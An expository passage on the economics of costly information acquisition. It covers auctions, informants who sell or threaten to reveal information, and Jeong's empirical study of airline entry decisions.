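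Bidders' values often move together. If an oil field looks promising to one company, it probably looks promising to others too. A company that learns more about the field's value to itself therefore also learns how high its rivals are likely to bid, which helps it avoid paying more than it needs to in a first-price auction. Persico (2000), in *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, proves that when values are related in this way, bidders have a stronger incentive to learn in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction. Persico's more general result is that information is worth more in more *risk-sensitive* decisions, and bidding is more risk-sensitive in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction.

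The seller's reserve price, the lowest bid he will accept, also affects how much information is worth to a buyer. In Ichihashi's example with one buyer, learning how much she values the item is worth 1/8 to her at a price of 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.2 or 0.8, because she would almost certainly buy at the low price and refuse the high one. *Optimal Auctions with Information Acquisition* (Shi, 2007) shows that buyers' incentives to learn grow as the reserve price approaches their average value.

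In Shi's model with one buyer, the seller should therefore always charge less than he would if her information were fixed. Lowering the price encourages her to learn if it would otherwise be above her average value, and discourages her if it would otherwise be below. Either change makes her more likely to buy. When there are enough bidders, the seller wants them to learn more, so he should move the reserve price towards the average value, whether it would otherwise be above or below it.

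### What an outside informant can charge

So far each player has bought information at a given cost. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, consider a "maven", someone who knows something relevant to a game but does not play in it. The maven changes the game by choosing which players to tell and what to tell them, and can make any of various outcomes the only equilibrium. Kamien and colleagues call the set of these outcomes the inducible set and use it to give a formula for the value of the maven's information.

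The two-state game shows why this value can be much larger than what a player would pay to learn the state. Suppose an informant knows the state and offers to sell this information secretly to player 2 at a publicly known price c. If c is just below 1, player 2 buys half the time, so the informant earns almost 0.5 on average. He can't earn more at any other price.

He could do better by threatening to tell her the state openly. If he told her, player 1 would lose 1 and player 2 would lose 1.7, so if they believed the threat, they would pay up to these amounts for his silence.

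In the zero-sum payment game with equally likely states, the informant could threaten to tell a player's opponent the state. Learning the state raises player 1's payoff by only 1/4, but she would pay up to 1/2 to learn it if the informant would otherwise tell only player 2, because that would leave her with nothing. Player 2 would pay the same amount for the same reason. The informant can collect these amounts only if the players believe he will carry out his threat, even though he gains nothing by doing so once a player has refused to pay.

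A seller of information may also prefer to sell a less precise version of it. Weber (2003), in *The Endogenous Value of Information*, describes joint work with David Croson on an adviser whose client uses his information to invest and pays him afterwards. If the information is very precise, the client invests aggressively and may lose so much that she cannot pay. The adviser can make her more cautious by adding noise. She will pay less for the noisier information, but he is more likely to receive the payment.

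### Estimating information choices from data

Researchers testing these theories usually cannot see what firms know or what they paid to learn it. Jeong (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, uses firms' actions to infer how much they learned. Earlier studies of market entry generally assumed that each firm knew exactly how much it would profit from entering, except for the effect of its rival's decision. In Jeong's model, a firm's profit also depends on a shock that it does not know in advance. Each firm decides how much to learn about the shock without seeing how much its rival has learned, and then both decide at the same time whether to enter.

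Learning costs k per unit of information, measured as it was for the buyer who learns secretly. If good and bad market conditions are equally likely, a signal that is right 80% of the time provides 0.193 units, and one that is right 60% of the time provides 0.020.

A firm with two options never pays for more than two signals, since distinguishing between signals that lead to the same action would be a waste of money. Learning therefore reduces to a choice of how likely the firm is to enter in each situation. Let v be its expected profit from entering, given the shock and what it believes about its rival, and let p be its overall probability of entering. Its best probability of entering in that situation is

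p e^(v/k) / (p e^(v/k) + 1 − p).

Suppose a market would bring a profit of 1 or a loss of 1, with equal probability. If k is 1, the firm enters 73% of the good markets and 27% of the bad ones. If k is 0.5, the firm learns more and enters 88% of the good markets and 12% of the bad ones.

To separate the effect of competition from other influences, Jeong needs a variable that directly affects one firm's profits but not its rival's. He uses an airline's presence at an airport, which is the share of routes from that airport that the airline serves. The data cover 7,882 pairs of US airports in the second quarter of 2010. Jeong treats all low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as another. Of these routes, 23% had at least one low-cost carrier and 77% had at least one other airline.

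The presence of low-cost carriers on a route lowered the other airlines' estimated profits, but the reverse effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Low-cost carriers acquired an average of 0.036 units of information per route, and the other airlines acquired 0.054. For a question with two equally likely answers, signals that are right about 63% and 66% of the time, respectively, would provide these amounts. The model fits the data better than one in which each airline knows its own profit shock exactly.

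Jeong suggests that low-cost carriers learn less because they concentrate on keeping costs down. The estimates cannot show that information costs them more or less than it costs other airlines, because doubling both k and all profits would leave every decision in the model unchanged, so Jeong sets k to 1 for both groups. Low-cost carriers may also learn less for another reason. Their estimated profits vary more with their presence at the airports, so on many routes they may have had a fairly clear answer before they learned anything else. Even an airline that did not care about keeping costs down would then have had little reason to pay for more information.
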